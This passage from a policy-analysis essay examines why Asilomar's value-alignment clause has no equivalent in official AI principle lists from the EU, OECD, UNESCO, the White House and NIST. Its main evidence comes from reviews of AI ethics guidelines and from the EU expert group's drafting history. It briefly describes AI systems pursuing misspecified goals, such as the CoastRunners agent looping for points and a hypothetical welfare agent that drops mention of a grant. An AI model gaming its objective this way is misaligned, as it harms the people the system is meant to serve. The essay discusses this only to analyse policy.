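Jobin and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, did the most thorough of the four reviews. They searched the web, followed references between documents, and had found 84 documents by April 2019. One researcher tagged the text with 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these 1,180 codes under 11 headings drawn from the ethics literature.

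Transparency was the most common category, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence and responsibility (60 each), privacy (47) and beneficence (41). The others were freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

"Aligning AI with human values" appears under beneficence as one of several strategies for promoting good, alongside advancing scientific understanding, minimising concentrations of power, and using customers' demand and feedback as proof of benefit. This gives alignment a lower status than it has in the Asilomar Principles. Under this classification, a developer could choose customer feedback instead of alignment and still be promoting good, but would not satisfy the Asilomar clause.

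The researchers cite IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and the AI principles of Smart Dubai, a government office, for this strategy. They don't cite Asilomar for it, although Asilomar was in their sample and its value alignment clause describes the same strategy. So at least three of the 84 documents mentioned alignment with human values. The researchers do cite Asilomar elsewhere under beneficence, for economic prosperity and for benefiting "as many people as possible". They may have filed the clause under another heading, or they may have meant their citations only as examples.

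This review therefore supports very different estimates of how common the clause's idea was. The estimate is 2 documents if only the explicit citations count, 41 if the clause is about doing good, and 60 if it is about preventing harm. The last two are far too high because they include every document that mentions well-being or security.

The list of codes for non-maleficence includes "non-subversion", an unusual word that is also the heading of Asilomar's Principle 17, on how those who control very advanced AI should treat social and civic processes. "Value alignment" is not among the codes for any category. Rarity alone can't explain the omission, because solidarity has its own category with only six documents. Jobin and colleagues warn that solidarity and sustainability may be getting too little attention, which they could notice only because they had counted both as categories.

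Smart Dubai's principles come from a public body and might contain the equivalent item that the five better-known official lists lack. The citation doesn't show whether they do, because "aligning AI with human values" could mean giving a system suitable goals or just respecting people's values while developing it.

### No row for alignment

Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, compared fewer documents but used narrower categories. His 22 issues include certification and the protection of whistleblowers. Privacy and fairness were the most common, in 18 guidelines each, followed by accountability in 17. He found 12 of the issues in Asilomar. None of the 22 is about a system's goals, so the count would probably have been the same without the clause.

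Two of his rules also made alignment harder to find. He excluded documents that refer only to a national context, including Smart Dubai's, which was one of the two that Jobin and colleagues cited for alignment. He also counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, unless the whole guideline consisted of brief mentions. By his figures, Asilomar has 646 words, while the 2019 edition of IEEE's document has more than 108,000. A single sentence on alignment would therefore count in Asilomar but not in IEEE's document. The rule is sensible, since a text that long is bound to mention almost everything, but it means that a document may mention an issue even if its cell in his table is blank.

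He also seems to have overlooked some of what the documents contained. In a preprint, Hagendorff (2019) wrote that none of the guidelines discussed existential threats, although Asilomar's Principle 21 names them. In the published version he put this less directly, but still wrote that none of the guidelines discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He considered the omission justifiable because the technology was "purely speculative". He may have been looking for the term AGI, which Asilomar doesn't use, but its last principle is about superintelligence. Zeng and colleagues had a topic covering both AGI and superintelligence, and concluded only that most of their documents ignored them. If a specialist could overlook a subject that takes up much of Asilomar's final section, reviewers could easily have overlooked single sentences about alignment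 elsewhere.

### Overlapping samples and shared wording

The reviews count many of the same documents, so combining them would not give a firmer answer. Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents include AI4People and all six of its sources, and Effy Vayena co-wrote both studies. Hagendorff left out a book on AI ethics because it only repeated the Asilomar principles, but he counted AI4People as a guideline alongside three of its sources: Asilomar, the Montreal Declaration and the Partnership's tenets. Asilomar's principles on privacy could therefore count twice, once directly and once through AI4People. The value alignment clause could count at most once, because it does not appear in AI4People's synthesis.

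Being in a review is also poor evidence of influence on policy. Jobin and colleagues found the Asilomar principles through a group of four web pages that collect links on AI ethics and policy, and FLI ran two of the four.

Jessica Fjeld, the lead author of another comparison, *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, told the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that there was "such a convergence around general themes". The method can be expected to produce some convergence, since more documents will share a more general theme. A bigger sample would not change that. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 guidelines, but a review of any size can count alignment only if the researchers code for it.

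*A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) also groups principles from at least ten sources, including Asilomar, into six categories, on the grounds that names and definitions differ between frameworks but "the basic idea is the same". That fairly describes privacy in most of these lists, but not the value alignment clause, which has no clear equivalent in the other lists the paper names, from the EU's expert group and the OECD.

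Two documents can share wording without one having taken it from the other. IEEE published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2016, before the Asilomar conference, so its title can't have come from the clause. IEEE's document may even have influenced the clause, since Patrick Lin named IEEE's principles among the proposals that preceded the Asilomar list.

AI4People's influence is just as hard to establish. *From What to How* (2019) compares AI4People's five principles, published in November 2018, with the EU, OECD and Beijing lists from spring 2019, and presents the similarities as an emerging consensus. Officials could have worked from the five principles, which would help explain why the EU and OECD lists lack the clause, or they could have reached similar lists by reading the same earlier documents as AI4People.

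Some researchers could object that the reviews do cover alignment, because it includes nearly everything in them. Gabriel and Ghazavi use the term "social value misalignment" for biased software, such as facial analysis that performs poorly for women and non-white people. On that view, all 68 documents on justice and fairness in Jobin and colleagues' review deal with part of alignment. *Norms for Beneficial A.I.* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2020) describes a broader version, in which a code of conduct would represent universal human values and an AI system aligned with the code would be indirectly aligned with all of humanity. Asilomar's other principles would then supply many of the values, and the clause would add the instruction to build them into the system.

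This is a good reason for a coder not to treat alignment as one value among others. But Russell argued that the damage comes from whatever people forget to list, so counting the values they did list can't show whether they dealt with the problem. To find requirements like the clause, a reviewer would have to record whether each principle applies to people's conduct or to the system's own goals. Floridi and colleagues noticed a similar distinction but set it aside.

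## Did the clause's wording keep it out of the lists?

The clause's wording probably made it easier to leave out of the lists, but officials adopted other principles with most of the same difficulties. The clause covers only highly autonomous systems, requires assurance that they align with "human values" without defining the term, and overlaps with the principles on safety, rights and human control. Officials or scholars have raised each of these points about AI ethics in general, but none of them was explaining why a list lacks the clause, and some wrote before it existed. Comparing the clause with the other 22 Asilomar principles helps test whether its wording mattered, because the same people approved them all at the same meeting and California endorsed them in the same sentence.

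### Which of the 23 principles have equivalents?

The table sorts the principles by whether the five official lists (from the EU's expert group, the OECD, UNESCO, the White House and NIST) contain something similar. "Clear" means that at least one list includes roughly the same principle, even if in a broader form. Advice to governments elsewhere in these documents doesn't count.

| Equivalent | Asilomar principles | Nearest official items |
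|---|---|---|
| Clear (10) | 6 Safety, 7 Failure Transparency, 8 Judicial Transparency, 9 Responsibility, 11 Human Values, 12 Personal Privacy, 13 Liberty and Privacy, 14 Shared Benefit, 15 Shared Prosperity, 16 Human Control | Safety, transparency, accountability, human rights, privacy, well-being, oversight |
| Partial (3) | 1 Research Goal, 17 Non-subversion, 21 Risks | Beneficial outcomes, democratic values, NIST's advice on catastrophic risks |
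| None (10) | 2 Research Funding, 3 Science-Policy Link, 4 Research Culture, 5 Race Avoidance, 10 Value Alignment, 18 AI Arms Race, 19 Capability Caution, 20 Importance, 22 Recursive Self-Improvement, 23 Common Good | – |

Some of these placements are debatable. Shared Prosperity counts as clear because the OECD wants inclusive growth, but a stricter reader might call that partial. Reclassifying it would not affect the value alignment clause.

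All ten principles with clear equivalents in the lists come from the middle group, "Ethics and Values", which has 13 principles. Non-subversion has a partial equivalent, and only the value alignment clause and the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons have none. The absence of the arms race principle is easy to explain, since it concerns relations between states, which a developer can't build into a product. Most of the research principles are missing for a similar reason, because funding and cooperation are not properties of an AI system. But the value alignment clause sets a standard for AI systems, as the safety principle does, and it is the only such principle in its group without even a partial equivalent.

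### Why an equivalent does not show influence

Officials had reasons other than Asilomar to write about the ten subjects, so the overlap doesn't show that Asilomar influenced official lists on those subjects and failed on the clause. Three months before the conference, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The council wrote that practitioners must keep AI systems governable, transparent and understandable. It noted that the administration had already raised concerns about justice, fairness and accountability in a 2014 report on big data. FLI's staff had begun with existing proposals, so the Asilomar list and the later official lists may draw on the same earlier sources.

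The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) gives federal agencies ten principles, including fairness, transparency and safety, and describes them as reflecting "longstanding Federal regulatory principles and practices". If officials would have put privacy in 99 out of 100 lists without Asilomar, its presence in a list is almost no evidence of Asilomar's influence.

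Fairness, by contrast, appears in all five official lists, usually as its own item, though no Asilomar principle is about it. The officials must have drawn on something else, at least for fairness.

One would therefore also expect the pattern in the table if the Asilomar list had no influence, because official lists would include the principles that had support elsewhere and omit the rest. Some officials did know the list. A 2019 OECD report described it among guidelines from outside government, and the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Comparison of AI guidelines* set FLI's principles beside those of the EU group and the OECD. These officials could have copied the value alignment clause, but finding an equivalent of another Asilomar principle in an official list doesn't show that officials copied that principle from Asilomar.

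### Were highly autonomous systems hypothetical?

American officials treated very advanced AI as a distant prospect. The National Science and Technology Council agreed with what it called the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-range fears about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Four years later, the Office of Management and Budget limited its guidance to "narrow" AI, which performs specialised tasks.

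Many researchers did not see general AI as a pressing concern. According to the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued at a 2016 White House conference that there was ample time to deal with general AI and that people should concentrate on jobs and privacy, though he gave a more nuanced view when an audience member questioned him. Hagendorff wrote in his 2019 preprint that "real" experts generally found the idea of strong AI rather absurd.

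However, a system can be highly autonomous without being general. The agent that drove in circles in CoastRunners could do nothing but play a game, and nobody approved its individual moves. The council's report has a case study on self-driving cars and drones, which the Department of Transportation was already working out how to regulate. The legal definition of AI in the budget office's memo includes systems that perform tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". So officials who dismissed general AI could still have applied the clause to existing systems.

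Although the council thought superintelligence should hardly affect policy, it wanted something like the clause for all AI. It wrote that practitioners must ensure that the operation of "AI-enabled systems" would "remain consistent with human values and aspirations". Like the clause, this wording covers values, duration and a degree of assurance, but it doesn't mention goals or high autonomy.

Their reasoning may still have made a separate item look unnecessary. They argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the long-term fears were justified, because dealing with today's security, privacy and safety risks was the best preparation for the speculative ones. FLI made a similar point in its report on the conferences, saying that people would also have to solve the near-term issues for general AI to be beneficial. This argument works only if the near-term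 agenda includes the problem of wrong goals, since an agency could spend years improving privacy without learning how to check what a system is trying to do.

In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) noted the council's remark that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life on Earth was a better comparison, and suspected that officials were deliberately understating AI's impact to avoid alarming the public. If so, a clause that sounded like science fiction could have put off even officials who privately took it seriously, but this rests only on Hibbard's suspicion.

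Comparing the clause with the other principles gives the scope explanation some support. Seven of the 23 principles are explicitly about advanced, highly autonomous or future AI (9, 10, 17, 19, 20, 22 and 23). Only one of the seven has a clear equivalent in the official lists, compared with nine of the other sixteen. That one is Principle 9, which makes designers and builders of "advanced AI systems" responsible for the moral implications of their work. But the official items on accountability dropped the limit and cover AI in general. Officials who liked value alignment could have left out "highly autonomous" in the same way, as Toby Walsh had wanted. The explanation is also weaker for later years, because the OECD had general-purpose AI in mind when it revised its principles in 2024 and still did not add an equivalent of the clause.

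### Did "assured" ask for the impossible?

Alongside the council's report, the White House published a research plan by NITRD, the federal programme for research on networking and information technology. The plan warns of "goal misspecification", a problem close to the King Midas problem, in which the goals programmed into a system do not match those the programmer intended. It asks researchers to develop algorithms that are "verifiably consistent with" laws, social norms and ethics, and calls this "clearly a very challenging task". The plan treats value alignment as a subject for investment, not as a requirement for developers.

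The Future of Life Institute (FLI) treated it similarly when preparing for the conference. *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which FLI wrote as input for brainstorming at Asilomar, lists research topics that include how to combine different people's preferences and how to act when unsure which moral view is right. Nobody could assure alignment with human values without at least partial answers to both. The work was still unfinished when GCRI (2022), a think tank on catastrophic risks, agreed with the federal plan's statement that designing value alignment into systems "remains an open research area".

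An official might reasonably refuse to demand something that researchers could not yet deliver. The Office of Management and Budget warned agencies against holding AI to "an impossibly high standard" that would deprive society of its benefits. It also advised against rigid rules that prescribe technical specifications, and preferred rules about performance. (The clause refers to how systems are designed, but it sets a result and leaves the method open, so this second warning barely touches it.)

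Consistent with this explanation, Hagendorff noticed that the guidelines most often mentioned subjects for which engineers had technical fixes or could develop them, such as accountability, privacy and fairness. Technology companies were already offering tools for reducing bias, but nobody sold a tool for checking whether a system's goals matched human values.

But the lists also contain things that nobody could assure. NITRD described the lack of methods "to ensure the safety and predictable performance of AI systems" as a critical gap, yet safety appears in every official list. Transparency had the same problem. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that it was typically impossible to give a straightforward explanation of why a trained model works, but officials later asked for explanations anyway. No toolkit measures the common good, yet 73% of the guidelines in Hagendorff's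 published version covered the common good, sustainability and well-being, the same share as safety, according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

Officials usually handled such difficulties by asking for less. In its 2019 principle on human rights and values, the OECD called for safeguards that are "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art". The council wanted practitioners to produce evidence that would give people "justified confidence" that unintended failures were unlikely, which is easier to achieve than proof. Either phrase could have replaced "assured". The difficulty of assuring alignment explains why the lists omit "assured", but an official who wanted value alignment could have kept the rest of the clause.

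A defender of this explanation could answer that alignment is harder than safety to test, even approximately. Engineers can estimate a self-driving car's crash rate from test journeys because everyone recognises a crash. But more tests of the welfare agent's letters would not help until someone counted the missing sentence about school clothes grants as a failure.

### Was "human values" too vague?

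NITRD made the case for this explanation before the Asilomar conference, when it wrote that ethical principles are usually somewhat vague and "hard to translate into precise system and algorithm design", and that ethical issues vary with culture, religion and belief. Human rights give officials a more definite standard. The OECD's commentary on its second principle refers to human rights "as defined in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights", but no comparable document defines human values.

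But vagueness did not keep fairness out of the lists. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines converged on five principles, one of them justice and fairness, but differed substantially over what these meant and how to put them into practice. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) argues that an emphasis on universal principles "papers over the fault lines" of the disagreements that gave rise to technology ethics.

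The disagreement about fairness persists even when people use precise numbers. Suppose a court uses software to assess 100 defendants from group A, of whom 50 will reoffend, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 will. The software labels 50 people in A and 20 in B as high-risk, and 80% of the labels in each group turn out to be right. The labels are equally reliable for both groups, which seems fair. But among people who will not reoffend, 10 of the 50 in A (20%) and 4 of the 80 in B (5%) are labelled high-risk. It seems unfair that those in A are four times as likely to be wrongly labelled. A rule that the software must be fair doesn't settle which comparison matters.

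Fairness had advantages that could make up for its vagueness. Laws against discrimination already existed, and the Office of Management and Budget mentioned them in its principle on fairness. The phrase "human-centred values" is a tougher test of whether vague wording kept the clause out, because it had neither a statute nor a measure behind it. The OECD adopted it anyway, and it appears in the current text of the OECD's principles in *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*. The budget office likewise told agencies to protect "American values", naming freedom, human rights, the rule of law and respect for intellectual property.

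Both bodies made the vague phrase usable by adding examples. Anyone adopting the clause could have done the same by taking examples from the next Asilomar principle, which names dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. These would not resolve conflicts between values, but the OECD's examples don't either.

Vagueness may have been a bigger obstacle in combination with "assured". A company can promise to respect human-centred values without defining them exactly, and a breach is hard to prove. If it must assure people that a system's goals align with those values, it needs a test, and the test needs a definition. The vague wording and "assured" might each have been acceptable in a softer sentence, but the combination requires firm evidence of conformity to an undefined standard, and no item in the five lists does.

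### Did officials think they had covered it already?

The OECD's commentary on its second principle is the clearest official evidence for any of the four explanations. It is undated but appears beside the 2019 wording. In it, the OECD warns that people might infringe human rights and human-centred values "deliberately or accidently" when they use AI. The OECD therefore considers it important to promote "values-alignment" in AI systems, which can help ensure that the systems' behaviours "align with human-centred values throughout their operation".

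The OECD's wording is very close to the end of the clause, "align with human values throughout their operation". The similarity doesn't prove where the OECD got the phrase, but it shows that the OECD didn't consider value alignment too hypothetical or too vague to recommend for AI systems in general.

The OECD explains the term differently. It defines values-alignment as designing systems "with appropriate safeguards", including the capacity for human intervention and oversight. Its principle already calls for safeguards and respect for rights and values, so anyone who followed it would be aligning their systems under that definition, and a separate item on alignment would be redundant. The commentary mentions the systems' behaviours but not their goals, which safeguards don't address. The welfare agent could count as aligned under the OECD's definition if officials could overrule it, even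 though its target would still be wrong.

NITRD's plan discusses goal misspecification in its chapter on safety and security, together with unpredictable learning and unfamiliar environments, and mentions "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" as a single topic for investment. The safety items in the official lists do not cover whether a system has the right goal, though a reader of the plan could reasonably assume that an item on safety would include alignment.

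People can also leave out alignment because they think it describes the whole list. The World Economic Forum (2024) defines value alignment broadly, as making AI systems' actions, decisions and results fit human values and ethical principles. Privacy, fairness and safety would then all be part of alignment, so it would not belong beside them as a separate item. This definition, too, leaves out goals.

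Short lists would have encouraged officials to merge overlapping ideas. The Asilomar list has 23 principles, including two on privacy, while the EU group's and NIST's lists have seven items each and the OECD's and the White House's have five each. At Asilomar, at least 90% of participants supported the clause even though the same list had principles on safety, human values and human control. They could include it without giving up anything else, but officials writing a five-item list would have had to drop another subject or broaden an existing item.

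This explanation fits the evidence better than the other three, but it rests heavily on one organisation's commentary, which doesn't show whether anyone proposed a separate item for value alignment. It also doesn't fully account for the treatment of fairness, which overlaps with human rights at least as much as value alignment overlaps with safety. The OECD put fairness under rights and values, but the other four lists gave it its own item. Overlap made it possible to merge value alignment into other items, but officials must have had some further reason to keep fairness separate while merging alignment.

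## Did the choice of drafters and topics keep it out?

The European Union's list leaves out value alignment, even though people who knew about the idea helped draft it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), was one of the 52 experts who wrote the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, and their first draft discussed value alignment by name. But they discussed it as a worry about self-improving machines in the distant future, and they never agreed on that subject.

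### The EU's experts

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in June 2018 and gave it nine months to write the guidelines and a second report on policy and investment. The Commission picked the members from 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. In *No red lines*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. The rest included academics in ethics, law and computer science, and people from consumer organisations and trade unions.

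Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019) reports that two of its researchers, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, advised the group. Another outsider, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, worked on passages for the guidelines with Thomas Metzinger, a Mainz philosopher and member of the group. Haggstrom (2019) wrote on his blog the day after the guidelines' publication that none of this work reached the final text.

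People who took the long-term risks of AI seriously were therefore involved, though they may have been a small minority. FLI had chosen everyone who voted at Asilomar, but in Brussels one of its founders held just one of the group's 52 seats, and his membership doesn't show what he argued for. Also, not everyone who worries about long-term risk advocates alignment. One of the long-term concerns in the group's draft was that conscious machines might suffer, which is about what people might do to AI.

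### How Asilomar reached the draft

The group started with work by another Commission advisory body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. The expert group's coordinator recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) that a representative presented that body's 2018 statement at the first meeting. The statement had nine principles based on the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

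The group based its own principles on AI4People's summary of six earlier lists. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published for consultation in December 2018, includes all five of AI4People's principles, from beneficence to explicability, and the experts credit AI4People with proposing and justifying them. So the EU's list resembles AI4People's because the experts used it directly, not only because both groups read the same earlier documents.

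A footnote in the draft names AI4People's six sources, starting with the Asilomar principles. The experts therefore knew of the Asilomar list, but they built on a summary of it that already left out the value alignment clause. They had little reason to search the original 23 principles for anything missing from the summary, because the Commission had asked them to build on and "rise above" abstract guidance of this kind.

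They derived ten requirements for AI systems from the five principles: accountability, data governance, design for all, governance of AI autonomy, non-discrimination, respect for human autonomy, privacy, robustness, safety and transparency. None of them is value alignment, but two resemble parts of it.

The requirement on governing AI autonomy, like the clause, concerns autonomous systems and assurance. The experts wrote that a more autonomous system needs more testing and stricter governance, and that how to go about "assuring" properties such as safety and "ethical conformity" depends partly on how autonomous the system is. They distinguished five levels of autonomy. A system at the lowest level only gives programmed responses, while one at the fourth level can make its own plans once it has a set of goals. This scale could have helped to define "highly autonomous", which the Asilomar list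 leaves undefined. But the experts judged such systems by human intent, wanting them to "continue to behave as intended", and did not ask whether the goals people gave a system were good.

In discussing respect for human autonomy, they considered recommender systems, search engines and virtual coaches, which can steer people's choices. They said a system that helps a user should promote the user's own preferences and make the user's well-being, "as explicitly defined by the user", central to how it works. This is closer to the clause because it concerns what the system is for. But it covers only one user's wishes, much like the answer AI researchers gave a Duck of Minerva contributor who asked what value alignment meant. It also repeats King Midas's mistake of relying on an explicit definition.

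### Value alignment as a distant worry

The draft discusses value alignment in a footnote to its section on "potential longer-term concerns". The footnote considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision by building more powerful successors. The experts feared that such an AGI "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built them in, because nobody could ensure that its goals would survive such a complex process.

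A simple calculation shows why repeated redesign is a problem. If each new generation has a 99% chance of keeping the original goals, the chance that they survive 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. (The numbers are invented, and a system might become better at preserving its goals as it improved.)

The footnote includes most of the ideas in the Asilomar clause: goals, human values, alignment and assurance. So at least some of the drafters knew the concept well. But they added that the problem did not yet apply to current AI, and they described it differently from Stuart Russell in two ways that make it look more remote.

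The footnote describes a problem that arises when a machine redesigns itself, after its designers have given it human values. Russell's problem arises earlier, when people try to say what they want and leave something out.

As a reason to think the long-term concerns were still far off, the experts also wrote that all current AI needs trained scientists and engineers "to precisely specify its targets". But Russell sees the danger in precisely specified targets. The CoastRunners agent and the welfare agent that stopped mentioning the school clothes grant both had such targets. Anyone who accepted the draft's account of current AI would have seen little use for an alignment requirement in 2019.

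FLI had listed self-improving AI among its "Longer-term Issues" and put the value alignment clause in a different section. The EU group discussed alignment as part of the problem of self-improvement, so anyone who thought AGI was science fiction had a reason to dismiss alignment too.

### The argument over AGI

Many people did think so. The experts warned at the start of the long-term section that it had been "highly controversial" among them and that they had not reached agreement. They admitted that the scenarios were speculative and perhaps very improbable, but argued that the potential harm justified spending money to learn more about them. They specifically asked the public to comment on this section.

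More than 500 people commented on the draft. Where the comments agreed, the group revised the text, for example by adding a section on what to do when ethical principles conflict. But the comments on AGI contradicted one another, as did those on "artificial moral agents", machines that would form their own moral judgements and act on them. Smuha writes that the contradictions reflected the division among the experts, who argued about the two subjects until the last hour of their last meeting. Most of the experts accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were real examples.

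There was a similar disagreement at Asilomar, where Dan Weld thought talk of superhuman AI was a distraction. But participants there still approved a principle on superintelligence, and the voting rules may help explain why.

At Asilomar, a principle needed 90% support, which in a group of 52 would let five people withhold theirs. The EU group worked by consensus and would vote only if it couldn't reach one. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of finding some passage unacceptable, independently of the others. The chance that at most five of the 52 object is about 96%, but the chance that nobody objects is only about 7% (0.95⁵² ≈ 0.07). Consensus was less of an obstacle than this suggests, because members could bargain and had to accept the guidelines as a whole, not every sentence. Even so, a subject that a few members strongly disliked was much more likely to be included at Asilomar.

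### Did industry remove it?

Metzinger blamed the companies, which he accused of organising ethical debates to delay regulation. In a newspaper article in April 2019, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they "ignore long-term risks", according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He also thought they were the best in the world on the subject. Häggström, who shared his disappointment, quotes another passage in which Metzinger says the draft's normative substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed".

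Some evidence supports this account. AlgorithmWatch reports that industry representatives pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document, and neither that term nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. Both terms concerned uses of AI that nobody should allow.

But Metzinger also exaggerated when he told AlgorithmWatch that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. Smuha quotes a passage from the final guidelines under which certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are "absolute". Under another passage, a system should not go ahead in its planned form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger's claim that the guidelines ignore long-term risks may also be overstated.

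Smuha's account also makes it less likely that industry was responsible in the case of AGI. She writes that on the most controversial points, including AGI, the dividing lines often "did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". If she is right, academics disagreed with other academics, and some people from companies may have agreed with Metzinger. Neither Smuha nor Metzinger was neutral, since she had coordinated the process and had a reason to defend it, and he had just seen his own work left out. Both could still be right, because companies could have weakened the red lines even if every stakeholder group was divided over AGI.

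Metzinger's complaint was about much more than alignment. In 2020 he and Coeckelbergh, a fellow member of the group, returned to it in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, a response to the Commission's White Paper on AI. They asked whether the ethicists in the group had been only a fig leaf.

The ten requirements in the December draft already lacked an alignment item, so neither the companies' lobbying over red lines nor the last-minute argument over AGI explains why the list has none. Deleting the long-term section would have removed a footnote about alignment but not a requirement. If anyone kept alignment off the list, they did it in the group's first six months.

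### What changed between the draft and the final text

The group revised the list after the consultation. The final version has seven requirements, four of which roughly combine pairs from the draft: robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, design for all with non-discrimination, and human autonomy with the governance of AI autonomy. Transparency and accountability stayed separate. The seventh, societal and environmental well-being, was not a requirement in the draft. The experts could therefore add a subject when enough of them wanted it, even while shortening the list.

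They also reduced AI4People's five principles to four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They dropped beneficence, which Smuha names alongside AGI as one of the most controversial points. Jobin and colleagues put alignment with human values under beneficence. A requirement about what a system should aim at fits naturally under a principle of doing good, whereas preventing harm only limits what the system may do. The new requirement on well-being restored some of beneficence, but as something to consider about a system's effects on society.

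The experts were willing to use the word "alignment". Their final guidelines said that trustworthy AI systems should be ethical as well as lawful, "ensuring alignment with ethical norms". Like the Asilomar clause, this wording combines alignment with some degree of certainty ("ensuring"). But it covers all AI systems without singling out AGI, and it doesn't mention a system's goals. It also appears in the explanation of why AI should be ethical as well as lawful, not among the seven requirements. The group could agree on alignment in this general sense while remaining divided over the long-term version.

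### What safety researchers asked for

The consultation let people who cared about alignment ask for it, so the response from CSER, where many researchers study catastrophic risks, is a useful test. In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Avin and Belfield praised the draft's list of requirements and did not propose adding value alignment. They also did not comment on the long-term section, although the experts had specifically asked for views on it.

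They emphasised two requirements, robustness and safety. They said they treated these as stand-alone requirements because other sets of AI principles often mention each individually and each has its own extensive field of research. Alignment also had a research field, but few other lists included it. If drafters prefer subjects that appear in earlier lists, a subject missing from the first few will be hard to get into later ones, whatever its merits.

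Most of their suggestions came from a February 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, which they had written with 24 other experts. It covered how criminals, terrorists and rogue states might use AI over the next five years. Their proposals included hardware with built-in security features, protection for whistleblowers, and red teaming, where specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. These are sensible precautions against misuse, but misuse is almost the reverse of the Midas problem. A terrorist's AI system may do exactly what he wants, and making it follow his intentions more closely would make it more dangerous.

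Formal verification, another of their suggestions, is closer to the clause because it offers the kind of certainty that "assured" seems to require. It means proving mathematically that a system will operate as intended, and they pointed out that it had already worked for a compiler and the core of an operating system. But engineers can prove only that a system meets its specification. They might prove that the welfare agent always chooses the letter with the shortest expected closing time, but the families would still lose the grant unless someone noticed that the specification was wrong.

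Avin and Belfield may have avoided the long-term section for a tactical reason. They advised the group to promote balanced accounts of AI instead of the "robot apocalypse" or the "automation boon", and suggested "dual-use" (technology with both helpful and harmful uses) as a more productive theme. Researchers who wanted officials to listen to them had good reason to avoid anything that sounded like science fiction, especially after the experts had publicly labelled the section controversial. Or they may have thought that misuse was more urgent, or that they had more practical advice on it.

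One submission can't show everything CSER's researchers and Tallinn wanted, since the researchers also gave advice in other ways and Tallinn could speak at meetings. But FLI made a similar choice in California a few months later, when it left alignment out of its letter on AB 976. Both organisations wrote about other subjects when they could tell a public body what its standards should contain.

### Absence, exclusion or low priority?

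Alignment had some advocates among the EU's drafters, so a complete absence of advocates can't explain why it was left out. It is harder to rule out that there were too few of them to win an argument. That would explain the omission if they had fought for an alignment requirement and lost, but Smuha and Metzinger describe a fight over AGI and long-term risks, not over adding alignment to the list.

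The case for exclusion has the same weakness. Metzinger was bitterly disappointed by what happened to the long-term material, and the most likely cause of what happened is other members' opposition to AGI. That is at best indirect evidence about alignment. Every member also had the right to refuse to sign the guidelines and to write a dissenting opinion, but none did. Metzinger signed a text he was not proud of, so a signature doesn't prove that a member was satisfied. Still, a member who considered alignment indispensable had a formal way to say so.

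Low priority is the explanation that best fits the evidence. It explains why alignment was already missing from the requirements in December, why Avin and Belfield didn't ask for it, and why nobody dissented. It overlaps with exclusion, since people give less priority to proposals they expect to be rejected. If Tallinn or CSER's researchers kept quiet about alignment because they foresaw opposition, that opposition partly caused their silence.

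The group's task also favoured other subjects. It had to turn each requirement into questions that developers could answer about their own systems, and members were uneasy about releasing even the questions they had without testing them first. According to the European Commission, organisations tried out the questions until December 2019, and the group published a revised checklist in July 2020. The group could take such questions from established practices in privacy and security, but nobody had a standard procedure for checking a system's goals.

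The checklist could still have included a useful question about what a system maximises and what the people affected by it value that this measure leaves out. A welfare office could have started to answer by talking to its caseworkers, without any opinion on AGI. But somebody would have had to propose the question, which required thinking of alignment as a problem for ordinary software, as Toby Walsh had urged in 2017.

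## When alignment later entered official texts, did it come from Asilomar?

Since 2023, governments have mentioned alignment in several prominent documents on AI, usually when discussing the risks of very capable models, but little in the wording suggests that they took it from the Asilomar clause. China's 2025 safety framework is the hardest to separate from Asilomar, because it reportedly lists value alignment among its principles for trustworthy AI. The other documents more likely took the term from researchers and AI companies, who were already using it when the models began to alarm officials.

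### Human intent at Bletchley

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at a summit hosted by the United Kingdom in November 2023. They warned of serious risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

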